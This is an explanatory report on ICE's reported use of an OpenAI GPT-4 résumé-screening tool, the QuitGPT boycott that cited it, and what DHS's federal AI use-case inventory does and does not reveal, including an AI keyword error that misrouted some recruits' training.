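# ICE's Reported Use of OpenAI Tools and the QuitGPT Boycott

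## The claim and its setting

QuitGPT is a consumer boycott that began in early 2026 and asks people to cancel ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI. Most of its reasons concern OpenAI's own conduct, above all its executives' political donations, but one concerns US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests, detains and deports people under immigration law and investigates cross-border crime. In February 2026 the campaign stated on its website that ICE's résumé-screening tool "is powered by OpenAI's GPT-4". GPT-4 is a family of language models that other software can use.

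The campaign's statement was accurate when it was made, but narrow. On 28 January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, published its yearly list of AI uses, which included an "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool" at ICE. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that the tool used GPT-4 to review résumés and score applicants for jobs at ICE, and that it had begun doing so that month. FedScoop treated it as a human resources tool, separate from the software that agents use in the field, and could not tell whether it was the same AI tool that NBC News had just linked to an error in the training of recruits. By mid-July DHS had marked the tool as retired, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

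### ICE and its hiring drive

The government created ICE in 2003 by merging the Customs Service with the Immigration and Naturalization Service. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which polices the borders and ports of entry, is also part of DHS, and for most of its history ICE had the smaller budget. Michigan Public's *How ICE grew to be the highest-funded U.S. law enforcement agency* (2026) puts ICE's budget at just under $6 billion in 2015 and usually around $10 billion in later years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, added about $75 billion, which ICE has up to four years to spend. If ICE spreads that money evenly over four years, it will have nearly $29 billion a year, including its ordinary budget. The administration's 2026 request for the whole Justice Department, including the FBI, was a little over $35 billion.

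The Illinois congresswoman Lauren Underwood (2025), in *DHS-Related Provisions in Public Law 119-21 (the “One Big Beautiful Bill Act”)*, divides ICE's share between two titles of the law, with $45 billion for detention in one and $29.85 billion in the other. The second sum is evidently the "$30 billion" that NOTUS's *New Federal Workforce Database Contradicts Noem’s Claim of 12,000 New ICE Agents* describes as money for hiring. It probably had other purposes too, since Bloomberg Government's *US Immigration Crackdown to Intensify With $150 Billion Infusion* also mentions arrest and removal operations, government attorneys, technology and detainee transport. The money was meant to add 10,000 ICE officers. The White House said the law would pay for all of them, with bonuses of $10,000 a year for four years.

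ICE offered recruits signing bonuses of up to $50,000, paid out over a five-year commitment, and up to $60,000 towards student loans. Starting salaries for deportation officers ranged from $51,632 to $84,277. NOTUS, citing The Washington Post, describes a plan to spend $100 million in a year on what ICE called "wartime recruitment", with advertising aimed at people interested in guns, UFC fights and patriotic podcasts. On 3 January 2026 the agency announced that 220,000 people had applied and that its force had grown from 10,000 to 22,000. *Securing Our Border* (2026), from the Office of the Speaker of the House, repeated the figures and said ICE had passed its hiring goal of 10,000 ahead of schedule.

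A new database from the Office of Personnel Management showed fewer hires at ICE, 7,114 since Trump's return to office, and 1,746 departures, for a net gain of 5,368. ICE did not answer NOTUS's questions about the difference. Timing may explain some of it, since Michigan Public reported that the database ran only to 30 November and missed hiring at the end of the year. But it could explain all of it only if ICE hired nearly 4,900 people in those last few weeks.

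On either count, ICE had about 22 résumés to read for each of the 10,000 planned posts, so a personnel office would understandably want software for a first sort. If the GPT-4 tool started in January 2026, as DHS reported, it came too late for most of the recruits ICE was celebrating on 3 January, but it could have affected later ones. ICE was still advertising for deportation officers in at least 25 cities, in a listing due to stay open until the end of September. Congress later passed a second law, the Secure America Act of 2026, which gave ICE nearly $39 billion more, partly for additional hiring, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute critical of the crackdown.

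### Minneapolis

The money also paid for operations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) linked the 2025 law directly to the scale of enforcement in cities such as Minneapolis, where the government was running what it called Operation Metro Surge. Laura Berlin (2026) writes in *It’s ICE or us*, an essay in favour of pressure campaigns against ICE's suppliers, that more than 3,000 federal agents went to Minneapolis and St Paul for the operation.

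On 7 January 2026 an ICE agent, Jonathan Ross, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The administration called the shooting self-defence, but eyewitnesses and outside experts disputed the claim that Good had been trying to hit the agent. On 24 January federal agents killed Alex Pretti. These two deaths were the immediate background to the boycott, and the phrase "killing Americans" appeared on its website, in reference to ICE, in the same passage as the résumé tool.

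They also intensified an older complaint that ICE was hiring too fast and training too little. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem to demand information on Ross's training, and Senator Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, called for an objective investigation and policy changes. Good's death is weak evidence for that complaint, because Ross had been an officer since 2007, first with the Border Patrol and then with ICE, and had joined long before the recruitment drive or any AI tool for reading résumés.

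ICE faced other criticism that month. Masked agents were stopping people in the street and taking them away in unmarked vehicles. Deaths in the agency's custody had reached their highest level in decades, with seven in December alone. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (2026) quotes a federal judge who wrote that ICE had probably violated more court orders in January 2026 than some federal agencies had in their whole existence. Among the agency's defenders, Ira Mehlman of the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which campaigns for less immigration, told NPR that the budget was in proportion to the task. Still, it was a bad time for any company to appear next to ICE on a public list, even for routine personnel software.

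### GPT-4 and ChatGPT

A large language model is a program that, after training on a large amount of text, can produce or score text in response to a written instruction. Its response can be an essay or a single number. To score a résumé, hiring software typically sends the model one message containing the résumé, the job description and an instruction to rate the match. The model returns a score, sometimes with a brief explanation. The software then shows the score to a recruiter or uses it to rank applicants, so the applicant never sees a chatbot and the recruiter may not either.

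GPT-4 is a model of this kind. ChatGPT is a finished product, an app with a chat window, accounts and paid subscriptions, and it runs on whichever models OpenAI chooses. As QuitGPT notes in a complaint about users' distress, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a later member of the GPT-4 family, when it released GPT-5. ChatGPT kept running with a different model.

Press coverage often confused ChatGPT, the app, with GPT-4, the model. Futurism wrote that ICE used a recruitment tool "powered by ChatGPT", which the campaign had not said. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026) referred to "ChatGPT-style models". The term "ChatGPT-4", which also appears in news reports, is worse because it combines the app's name with the model's number, so readers can't tell which is meant. Officials typing résumés into a chat window would be a different practice, with different risks, from a scoring program sending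 résumés to GPT-4 in the background. The DHS entry, as FedScoop reported it, fits the second.

Calling ICE's tool "ChatGPT" is inaccurate, but the error does little harm to the boycott's reasoning. A boycott puts pressure on a company through whatever its customers can stop buying, and OpenAI makes both the ChatGPT app and the model behind ICE's tool. Still, the tool could have kept running exactly as before when someone cancelled a ChatGPT subscription, so TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* had reason to add the words "however tenuous" when it mentioned ChatGPT's connection to the agency.

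### Direct and indirect supply

A federal agency can get OpenAI's technology directly from OpenAI or through a third party, so the name of a model does not show who sold it.

OpenAI supplies an agency directly when the agency buys from the company itself or under a government-wide agreement with it. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, arranged such an agreement in August 2025. It offered agencies ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025).

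Supply is indirect when the agency uses an OpenAI model through another company's cloud or software. The clearest example is Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, where an agency that already rents computing can run an OpenAI model. Even ChatGPT Gov, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for public bodies in 2025, can run in Azure (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A software firm can also build a product around GPT-4 and sell it to an agency under its own brand.

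It is not always easy to tell from outside whether an agency bought a model directly or got it through another company. The successor to the $1 deal, which GSA expected to take effect on 1 October 2026, halves the price of usage and lets agencies order directly, through resellers or in cloud marketplaces. The route matters for blame because a company that signs a contract with an agency has chosen its customer, while one whose model reaches the agency inside another firm's product may not have. The second company can still set rules for what its resellers' customers do. The campaign's sentence fits either route, since "powered by" describes the technology without identifying the seller.

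### The campaign and the order of events

QuitGPT's organisers described themselves on the site as "a group of democracy activists", some public and some anonymous. TechRadar called them a loose coalition of activists and digital organisers. A political donation, rather than ICE, first prompted them to act. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information safely, they said they were reacting to the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given to MAGA Inc. MAGA Inc. is a pro-Trump super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates directly. TechRadar reported that the résumé tool was what finally led others to join.

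The site also accused OpenAI of funding a second super PAC to fight AI regulation, feeding delusions and emotional dependence in users, planning advertisements in ChatGPT, lobbying for data centres regardless of the environmental harm, and abandoning its nonprofit mission.

The sentence about GPT-4 was on the site by 3 February 2026, six days after DHS published its list. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon became an issue only after the boycott launched, though many people now associate the two. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, concerns military work and is separate from anything at ICE.

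| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2025 | Trump signs the law that gives ICE about $75 billion; the hiring surge follows |
| 3 January 2026 | ICE announces 12,000 new officers and agents |
| 7 January 2026 | An ICE agent kills Renee Good in Minneapolis |
| Mid-January 2026 | NBC News reports that an error in an AI résumé tool sent recruits to offices without training |
| 24 January 2026 | Federal agents kill Alex Pretti |
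| 28 January 2026 | DHS publishes its AI inventory, with the GPT-4 résumé tool in it |
| By 3 February 2026 | QuitGPT's website is live and carries the claim about ICE |
| By 3 March 2026 | OpenAI has signed its Pentagon agreement and revised the terms |
| Mid-July 2026 | DHS posts an updated inventory that marks the résumé tool as retired |

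## The government's own list of AI uses

The sentence about GPT-4 on QuitGPT's website comes from one row of a government spreadsheet. Every year, each civilian federal agency has to post on its website an AI inventory, which lists what it uses artificial intelligence for. Each row covers a "use case", meaning one purpose for which the agency builds, buys or uses AI, rather than one product. A use case can involve several language models, each of which can also be used in many other rows.

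Donald Trump introduced the requirement in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960, and Congress made it law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. Some agencies were slow to comply. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, which was more than three years after the Act. DHS has kept one since 2022.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, set the rules for the January 2026 lists in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Agencies had to send OMB their inventories by 22 December 2025 and post a public version by 28 January 2026. The administration moved the public deadline from 2 December because of the 43-day government shutdown, according to FedScoop (2026). OMB also gathers the agencies' files on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, as the *2025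 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. Government Executive (2026) reported that the combined list had grown by 105 per cent from the previous year's 1,757 uses, which makes about 3,600.

### What agencies must list and what they may leave out

OMB told agencies to include a use when in doubt. They must list AI that is being developed or bought, in a limited trial, in full operation or retired. This applies whether the agency built the software, bought it or got it as a feature of another system. For each use, the agency fills in a form with fields for the purpose, outputs, starting date, vendor, training data and whether the system handles personal information.

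The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventories, as are national security systems elsewhere in government and most basic or applied research. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon would therefore not appear in the inventories, whatever its size.

OMB lets an agency report twenty common office uses of AI collectively, by certifying that it does them. These include drafting documents, summarising long reports, writing code and sorting email. An ICE employee could draft memos with a commercial chatbot all year without the agency having to give that chatbot a separate entry. High-impact uses can't be reported this way.

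Agencies may also withhold a use from the public version if publishing it would conflict with the law, for instance under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. They are supposed to remove only the details they must and publish the rest. OMB ruled out withholding a use to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. DHS describes its own list as covering "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses, in a passage quoted in the *Glossary* of DHS AI Explorer, a website that presents the department's data in readable form. How much an agency publishes depends largely on what it regards as sensitive. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), 65 of the 126 active uses in June 2025 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal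 agencies for Congress. A tax agency's proportions may not carry over to ICE, but they show that a public inventory can omit more than half of an agency's active uses.

### The high-impact label

A White House memorandum of 3 April 2025, M-25-21, defines an AI use as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This is the category that matters most for the résumé tool. It replaced two Biden-era categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting".

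If an AI use is labelled high-impact, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, have someone independent review it and keep monitoring it for harm. It must also train the people who operate the system and provide a fail-safe and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these safeguards in place. After that, they had to stop any high-impact use that lacked a safeguard, unless the safeguard had been waived. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer then had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary.

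Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported in October that a new provision lets DHS's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses. The change came too late to affect the résumé tool, but it could affect a successor.

M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for certain purposes, such as law enforcement and biometrics. An agency can rebut the presumption by finding that the system does not meet the definition. Among DHS's active uses in January, FedScoop counted 51 that the department labelled high-impact, including the résumé tool, and 46 that it had "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", many of them at ICE and Customs and Border Protection.

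### The résumé-screening entry

The official text of the entry is in DHS's file, which the department posted on 28 January, and in OMB's consolidated file. FedScoop summarised the entry in its report on the new inventory but did not reprint it.

| Field | ICE's entry, as FedScoop reported it |
|---|---|
| Name | AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool |
| Purpose | Review the résumés of job candidates |
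| Output | A score for each candidate |
| Model | OpenAI's GPT-4 |
| Start | January 2026 |
| Impact label | High-impact |
| Pre-deployment testing | In progress |
| Impact assessment | In progress |
| Independent review | In progress |
| Monitoring protocols | In development |

The mention of the model is odd because OMB's form has no field for it. Agencies must name the vendor if they bought a system and describe any data used to train or test it, but they don't have to identify the underlying model. ICE or DHS must therefore have volunteered "GPT-4" in another answer, most likely a free-text one. The entry would still have met the rules if it had said "a commercially available language model", as ICE wrote elsewhere in the same inventory, and QuitGPT would then have had no mention of GPT-4 to quote.

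FedScoop's summary does not identify a vendor, so OpenAI's supply to ICE could have been direct or indirect.

It is also unclear how ICE used the scores. Recruiters may have glanced at them after reading each résumé, or they may have opened only the files above a cut-off, in which case the scores would have largely determined the outcome. The high-impact label suggests the heavier use, because by definition it applies only where the output is a principal basis for a decision, but an official who was unsure may have chosen it out of caution. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, complained to FedScoop that descriptions in the inventory were too thin for such prominent uses.

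### In use, but still under test

The entry appears to contradict itself. ICE reported that the tool had started in January but also that pre-deployment testing was still going on. At least three explanations are possible, and they have different implications for the claim that ICE "used" GPT-4 to screen applicants.

ICE may have switched the tool on before finishing the tests. The rules still allowed this in January, because the deadline for safeguards was more than two months away. ICE was doing the same with a much more consequential system, Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records. Its agents had been using the app since May 2025. Eight months later, according to FedScoop, ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment or monitoring protocols, and had not set up a fail-safe or a way to appeal.

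January may instead have been the start of a trial. The form has one date field, in which an agency enters either the day a use became operational or the day its pilot began. OMB defines a pilot as a use in a "limited test or pilot capacity", so ICE could have been testing GPT-4 on a batch of real applications. ICE's answers to the questions about testing, impact assessments and the other safeguards are mild evidence against this reading, because OMB requires them only for high-impact uses in full deployment. But ICE may have filled in more than it needed to.

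ICE's entry was due at OMB on 22 December 2025, before the tool's listed start date in January. Either someone added or revised the entry in the following weeks, or the January date was originally a forecast. If it was a forecast, the entry would record a plan, and the tool may have started late.

The first reading seems the most likely, mainly because DHS had already shown with Mobile Fortify that it was willing to put a system into service before completing the paperwork. DHS also published the entry at the end of January, when ICE would have known whether the GPT-4 tool was running. Still, the entry better supports the claim that ICE reported it had begun using GPT-4 than the claim that GPT-4 screened ICE's recruits. The form has no field for volume, so even the full entry could not show how many applicants the model scored.

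### What "retired" means

Sources differ on the date of the mid-2026 update in which DHS marked the résumé tool as retired. *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* (Wilkinson, 2026) puts it in July, while *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates it 12 June. Both may be right if DHS completed the file in June and posted it a month later. FedScoop's report on the update fits this sequence, since it mentions a Transportation Security Administration tool that went live on 11 June. ICE would then have dropped the résumé tool less than six months after starting it.

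Wilkinson doesn't say why ICE retired the résumé tool, which was one of several it had recently given up. Another was a system that evaluated whether noncitizens could stay in their communities during their immigration cases. This sounds like the Hurricane Score, which New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) describes as an estimate of the risk that an immigrant will fail to appear in court. ICE's reason for retiring the résumé tool may therefore have had little to do with résumés or OpenAI.

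The April deadline may explain the tool's retirement, but the only evidence is the timing, which also fits other explanations. In January at least four of the tool's safeguards were unfinished, and by 3 April ICE had to complete them, obtain a waiver or stop using the tool. OMB had also told agencies to update their inventories to reflect compliance with that deadline, so a tool retired because of it would show up in a mid-year update. However, ICE had announced in early January that it had passed its hiring goal, which would have left it with less need for a sorting tool. The press had also reported that an AI error sent some recruits out untrained. The boycott is another possible explanation, though nothing in the reporting on the retirement connects the two.

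Under OMB's definition, a use is retired once the agency has discontinued its "development and/or use", which covers a system that ICE abandoned before it scored a real applicant. DHS AI Explorer's glossary defines the term more narrowly as "No longer in use; decommissioned." On OMB's wording, the retirement does not establish whether the tool was running in January. It also does not show that ICE has stopped applying AI to résumés. A replacement would appear in a new row with a new identifier, and if its description left out the model, readers could not tell whether it used GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, or neither.

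An agency must list a retired AI use in one more inventory and may then omit it. In a few years, ICE's list may no longer include the tool, and readers will need archived versions to see what QuitGPT was talking about.

### The models inside Palantir's tools

ICE disclosed less about language models in its enforcement work. Two entries in DHS's inventory involve Palantir, a data-analysis company that has long worked for ICE and first appeared in the inventory in January.

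The first, DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, covers the tip line the public uses to report people and suspected crimes to ICE. A language model writes a short English summary of each online tip, whatever language the sender used, and recommends a category from a fixed list of case types. Analysts see the summary before reading the details, and the tool helps them pick out tips in urgent categories. The entry lists 2 May 2025 as the start date and Palantir as the vendor.

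ELITE is used at a stage closer to arrest. According to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the system has been in operation since 7 June 2025. Its language models extract addresses from the often untidy text of rap sheets and warrants and put them in a standard form. Officers in ICE's deportation branch then review the leads, decide which are worth acting on, and share those with other offices to coordinate operations.

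Both entries describe the technology in nearly the same words. The systems use "commercially available large language models" that their providers trained on public data, with no additional training on ICE's data. ICE does not name the providers, which could include OpenAI or any of its competitors, and the plural "models" could mean more than one company. The form asks for the vendor, which is Palantir, so the entries can be complete by OMB's standards without naming the company whose model processes the warrants.

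If ELITE used OpenAI's model, the company would be much more closely connected to the raids that angered QuitGPT's supporters than it was through the résumé tool. If not, the résumé tool may have been OpenAI's only part in ICE's listed work. The inventory doesn't show which is true, so it gave the campaign no basis for claiming more than it did when it cited only the entry that named a model.

DHS also labeled the two kinds of tool differently, and the difference is hard to defend. It judged tip processing not high-impact. It presumed ELITE high-impact but then exempted it, on the grounds that the system only produces addresses and that officers check them before acting. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, told FedScoop that the classifications were "jarring to see". Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution was milder and noted that "principal basis" sets a high bar.

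In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), Froude, an analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, argues that it is a fallacy to treat a system as low-risk because a human reviews its output. New America had made a related point about the 2024 inventory, citing research that suggests people rely heavily on an AI's recommendation when they make the final decision.

DHS applied its reasoning about human review inconsistently. It exempted ELITE but labelled the GPT-4 résumé tool high-impact, even though recruiters presumably also reviewed that tool's scores before hiring anyone. As a result, the April deadline covered software for choosing ICE's officers but not software that helps those officers find people to arrest. The mid-year revision drew similar complaints. An expert quoted by FedScoop said every downgrade needed at least a written justification, and that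 DHS had been inconsistent in providing them.

### Other entries that name OpenAI

It is unclear whether the résumé tool is the only entry in DHS's inventory that names OpenAI. Neither FedScoop nor Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) mentions another in its coverage of the January list. That doesn't rule one out, because both outlets picked out the entries they found newsworthy and neither sorted the whole inventory by vendor or model.

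A keyword search of the complete file would show which entries name OpenAI, but it would probably undercount the company's presence. It would miss every entry worded like Palantir's, and any OpenAI model that DHS used through a cloud provider if the vendor field named only the provider. It would also miss everyday drafting and summarising, which agencies may report collectively. For example, Nextgov mentions that DHS launched an internal chatbot in December 2024 but doesn't identify the model behind it.

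A newer project at ICE shows how long such a gap can last. The agency has been building STELLA, a platform meant to give its developers secure access to language models. The inventory lists it as the ICE Enterprise AI Assistant, and in July it was still marked as pre-deployment. Wilkinson obtained ICE's answers to a Freedom of Information Act request and found that the agency had not disclosed which outside AI companies were involved in the development. ICE replied that it was still deciding on the architecture and the models. An inventory entry written at that stage could hardly name OpenAI or any other company, and no rule would require ICE to add the name later unless the company were itself the vendor.

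### Why the totals differ

Press reports give two totals for the January inventory. FedScoop described 205 active uses at DHS, made up of the 51 high-impact ones, the 46 exempted ones and 108 others whose classification was never in question. Nextgov reported 238. The two were almost certainly counting different things. An inventory has to include uses that the agency has retired since the previous one, and these would account for the 33 extra entries. Totals for the 2024 inventory differed in the same way. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* counted 158 active uses, while New America put the total at 198.

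Nextgov wrote that DHS was deploying all 238, which cannot be right if some were retired. FedScoop's lower figure isn't the number of working systems either, because "active" normally includes projects still in development.

Two easily confused counts are both 51. FedScoop reported 51 high-impact uses across DHS, while Nextgov reported 51 uses at ICE alone, regardless of label. ICE's total had nearly doubled in a year, and 29 of its 51 uses were for law enforcement. By September, after the retirements, ICE was developing or using more than 40, according to Wilkinson.

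### How far to trust the list

GAO has examined these inventories several times and has usually found problems. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), its review of the civilian agencies, compared 20 inventories with the government's instructions. Five were comprehensive, and the other 15 contained incomplete or inaccurate data, such as a missing development stage. Two agencies had listed software that they later decided was not AI. GAO told DHS, among other agencies, to correct its inventory. DHS agreed and submitted its 2023 inventory in March 2024, but GAO found that gaps remained.

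GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that DHS's inventory listed two cybersecurity uses at the time, and that officials told the auditors one of them was not AI. DHS acknowledged that it did not check whether the things on its list were AI. Two entries are a tiny sample, but Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024) quotes the auditors as saying the error "raises questions about the overall reliability" of the inventory. DHS responded with new guidance in October 2024. Each of its agencies now has an inventory manager who is responsible for accuracy and consults people with technical knowledge of each use, and a department-wide lead reviews what the agencies submit. GAO accepted this as a sufficient response to its recommendation.

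Omissions have been the larger problem. In February 2025 the DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, reported that DHS had at first left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting. Nextgov notes that ICE's facial recognition system was one of them. According to EconoTimes, DHS had these uses on its internal list but excluded them from the public one without formal justification. The entries that did appear were often incomplete. New America found that DHS's 2024 inventory left three important questions unanswered in 90 per cent of cases: those on adverse impact, differences between demographic groups and appeals.

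GAO reviewed the January 2026 inventory in February and found that it contained the required information, EconoTimes reported. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) accuses DHS and ICE of falling short of even the Trump administration's minimal standards. EconoTimes explains the difference by noting that GAO checked whether the required information was present, while the critics asked whether the public could use it to judge a system's risks. That explains part of the disagreement, but GAO's finding is still hard to reconcile with the accusation that the agencies missed the administration's own standards. The Palantir entries suggest that the requirements are partly at fault.

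For the claim about GPT-4, the kind of error matters more than the number. The auditors and the inspector general mostly found that agencies had omitted uses, left fields blank or, occasionally, mistaken ordinary software for AI. They reported no case of an agency naming the wrong company's model. An official might have written "GPT-4" loosely for a later version such as GPT-4o, but is unlikely to have named OpenAI's model by accident. The GPT-4 entry is therefore fairly trustworthy, though the lack of other entries is very weak evidence that there were no other such uses.

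Late reporting makes a tool's absence from the inventory even weaker evidence that an agency isn't using it. GAO found that several AI tools the IRS had bought under contract to help build criminal cases were missing from the inventory. Of the uses that were listed, 27 appeared several months after work on them began, and another 11 appeared a year or more after. If ICE is similarly slow, systems it was already using in January 2026 may not appear in a public inventory until 2027 or 2028.

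## What officials said about AI in ICE hiring

Before DHS published its inventory, officials had twice described ICE using AI to read résumés. In November 2025 the agency's technology chief praised the practice at a conference, and in January 2026 two unnamed officials told NBC News that it had gone wrong. Neither account names OpenAI or any other supplier. The dates suggest the tool that failed was not the GPT-4 tool in the inventory, but the evidence doesn't rule out that they were the same.

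### The error in the fall of 2025

ICE recruits who had already worked in law enforcement could join the "LEO (law enforcement officer) program", a four-week online course. All other recruits had to attend an eight-week course at the Federal Law Enforcement Training Center (FLETC) in Georgia, which covered immigration law and firearms and included fitness tests.

NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026) reported that ICE had used an AI tool to find applicants who qualified for its law enforcement officer (LEO) program. Two officials, who were not authorised to speak publicly, said the tool flagged anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", including compliance officers and people who had written that they hoped to become ICE officers. One of the officials said ICE then "found out a bunch of the people who were LEOs weren't LEOs".

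The officials said the tool flagged most new applicants, many of whom had never worked for a police force or federal law enforcement agency. ICE noticed the error in mid-fall, more than a month into its recruitment surge, and began reviewing new hires' résumés by hand. By then, some of the misclassified recruits were in field offices. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* includes parts of an earlier version of the story, in which one official said ICE would "have to bring them back to FLETC". The officials did not know how many recruits had missed the proper training, or how many of those had gone out to make arrests. They said field offices give new officers further training before sending them onto the street, and that the misclassified recruits had most likely received it.

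Later findings about the online course make the error look more serious than a difference between four and eight weeks of training. In December 2026 the DHS inspector general published an audit of how ICE had trained its new deportation officers. The vast majority of experienced recruits finished the online course in fewer than ten days, and five finished in under two hours, according to MPR News' *Trump’s ICE hiring surge came with steep cuts to officer training* (2026). Recruits could retake the exams as often as they liked, and one passed on the 32nd attempt. ICE had previously taught these recruits in person for 29 days.

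The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE skipped basic checks in rush for recruits, whistleblower says* (2026) reported that recruits with police experience also faced less scrutiny in their background checks. If ICE's vetting staff relied on the same classification, a compliance officer whom the tool mistook for a police officer could have had a lighter background check as well as less training. The officials who spoke to NBC discussed only training.

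### DHS's figure of 200

A DHS spokesperson confirmed to NBC News that a "technological snag" had affected about 200 hires, who then reported to FLETC for full training. The spokesperson added that ICE had put no one on enforcement duties without "appropriate training and credentials". The confirmation makes the basic story much more credible than most anonymously sourced reports, because the department had good reason to deny it.

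The explanation involving the word "officer" is less certain because it comes only from the two officials, and DHS did not explain the cause in its published replies. The officials could have known that the tool misclassified recruits, and seen some of the résumés, without knowing how the software worked.

The figure of 200 recruits comes only from DHS. In a longer reply, published in The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie's Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error*, the department said the 200 were less than 2 per cent of 12,000 hires. It also said, "Two-thirds of the applicants were not hired." This may refer to the applicants whom the tool misclassified, in which case there were about 600 of them and ICE hired 200. It can't refer to everyone who applied to ICE, since about 95 per cent of the 220,000 applicants had not been hired.

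DHS's percentage also makes the problem look smaller because it counts all new hires, including those whom ICE had correctly sent to Georgia. A better comparison counts only the recruits who took the online course. ICE told Congress in April 2026 that it had 11,006 new recruits, and 5,423 of them appear to have trained online, according to a letter from House Oversight Democrats (2026). Two hundred is nearly 4 per cent of those 5,423.

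One of the officials told NBC News that because the misclassified recruits had to be recalled, ICE had not put 10,000 new officers on the street in 2025, although it had met the goal on paper. If DHS's figures are right, the recalls alone can't explain the shortfall, because 12,000 hires minus the 200 recalled still leaves 11,800. Either the error affected far more people than DHS admitted, or ICE fell short for other reasons. The second explanation seems more likely, because even in April only 7,792 of the new recruits had finished training and were fully operational, so ICE would have missed 10,000 even without the AI tool's error.

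DHS also told The Daily Beast that it expected experienced officers to make up more than 85 per cent of new hires. The April figures do not fit that estimate well. Of the recruits who had finished training, 2,369 had not taken the online course, and another 973 were still in residence, presumably at the academy. Together, these two groups made up about 30 per cent of all new recruits. Unless ICE was sending many experienced officers to the academy anyway, experienced officers probably made up about 70 per cent of new recruits at most.

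The "full training" that DHS promised the 200 had become much shorter. New recruits without police experience used to receive 543 hours of instruction over 72 days. MPR News reported that ICE revised the course four times in the fall of 2025, cutting it to 297 hours over 42 days. Anyone who returned to Georgia after those revisions received about half as much instruction as earlier recruits.

### How a keyword can mislead

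A rule like the one officials described to NBC can produce many errors. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply, and 200 of them have police experience. All 200 use the word "officer" in their résumés, but so do 150 of the other 800, because they worked as compliance or loan officers or wrote that they wanted to be an ICE officer.

A rule that looks for the word flags 350 people:

- 200 correctly, because they have police experience
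- 150 wrongly, because they only mention the word

Of the 350 applicants the rule flagged, 150, or about 43 per cent, don't belong on the short course. Yet the rule found every former police officer and correctly left out 650 of the 800 people without experience. An official who checked only whether it missed qualified candidates would have concluded that it was working perfectly.

The error rate depends heavily on who applies. If 850 of the 1,000 applicants instead had police experience, roughly the share DHS claimed among its hires, the rule would flag about 878 people. About 28 of those, or 3 per cent, would be mistakes, assuming the other 150 applicants mentioned "officer" at the same rate as before, a little under one in five. This could reconcile some of what DHS and NBC's officials said, because the same crude rule could flag most applicants and still send only a small share of hires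 to the wrong course if most of those it flagged were former police.

ICE's actual applicants probably used the word more often than those in the example. ICE was hiring deportation officers, so anyone who put that job title at the top of their résumé would have triggered the rule.

Checking by hand would take fairly little work. In the first version of the example, a reviewer could catch all 150 mistakes by reading the 350 flagged résumés, without reading the other 650. But the reviewer would have to look for evidence of police work, not just confirm that the word was there.

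### What ICE's technology chief said

The on-the-record account is much more favourable. Dustin Goetz, ICE's acting chief information officer, told a cybersecurity conference in Virginia in November 2025 that his office had received about 60,000 applications and that reading them in the traditional way "would take us years", according to Nextgov's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program*. He said staff used AI to go through "a huge amount of resumes" in three or four days, and estimated that this had saved about two years of work.

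MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that Goetz's office formed a "strike team" to put data from the federal job site USAJOBS and other sources into a standard format. According to the publication, AI then helped sort the résumés, and a person checked its work on applicants' qualifications.

The 60,000 applications were most likely for technology jobs. Both publications link them to the chief information officer's office, in reports about recruiting technical staff. Nextgov discusses law enforcement hiring separately and says ICE would probably fill those jobs through direct-hire authority, which lets an agency recruit faster when it can show a severe shortage of candidates.

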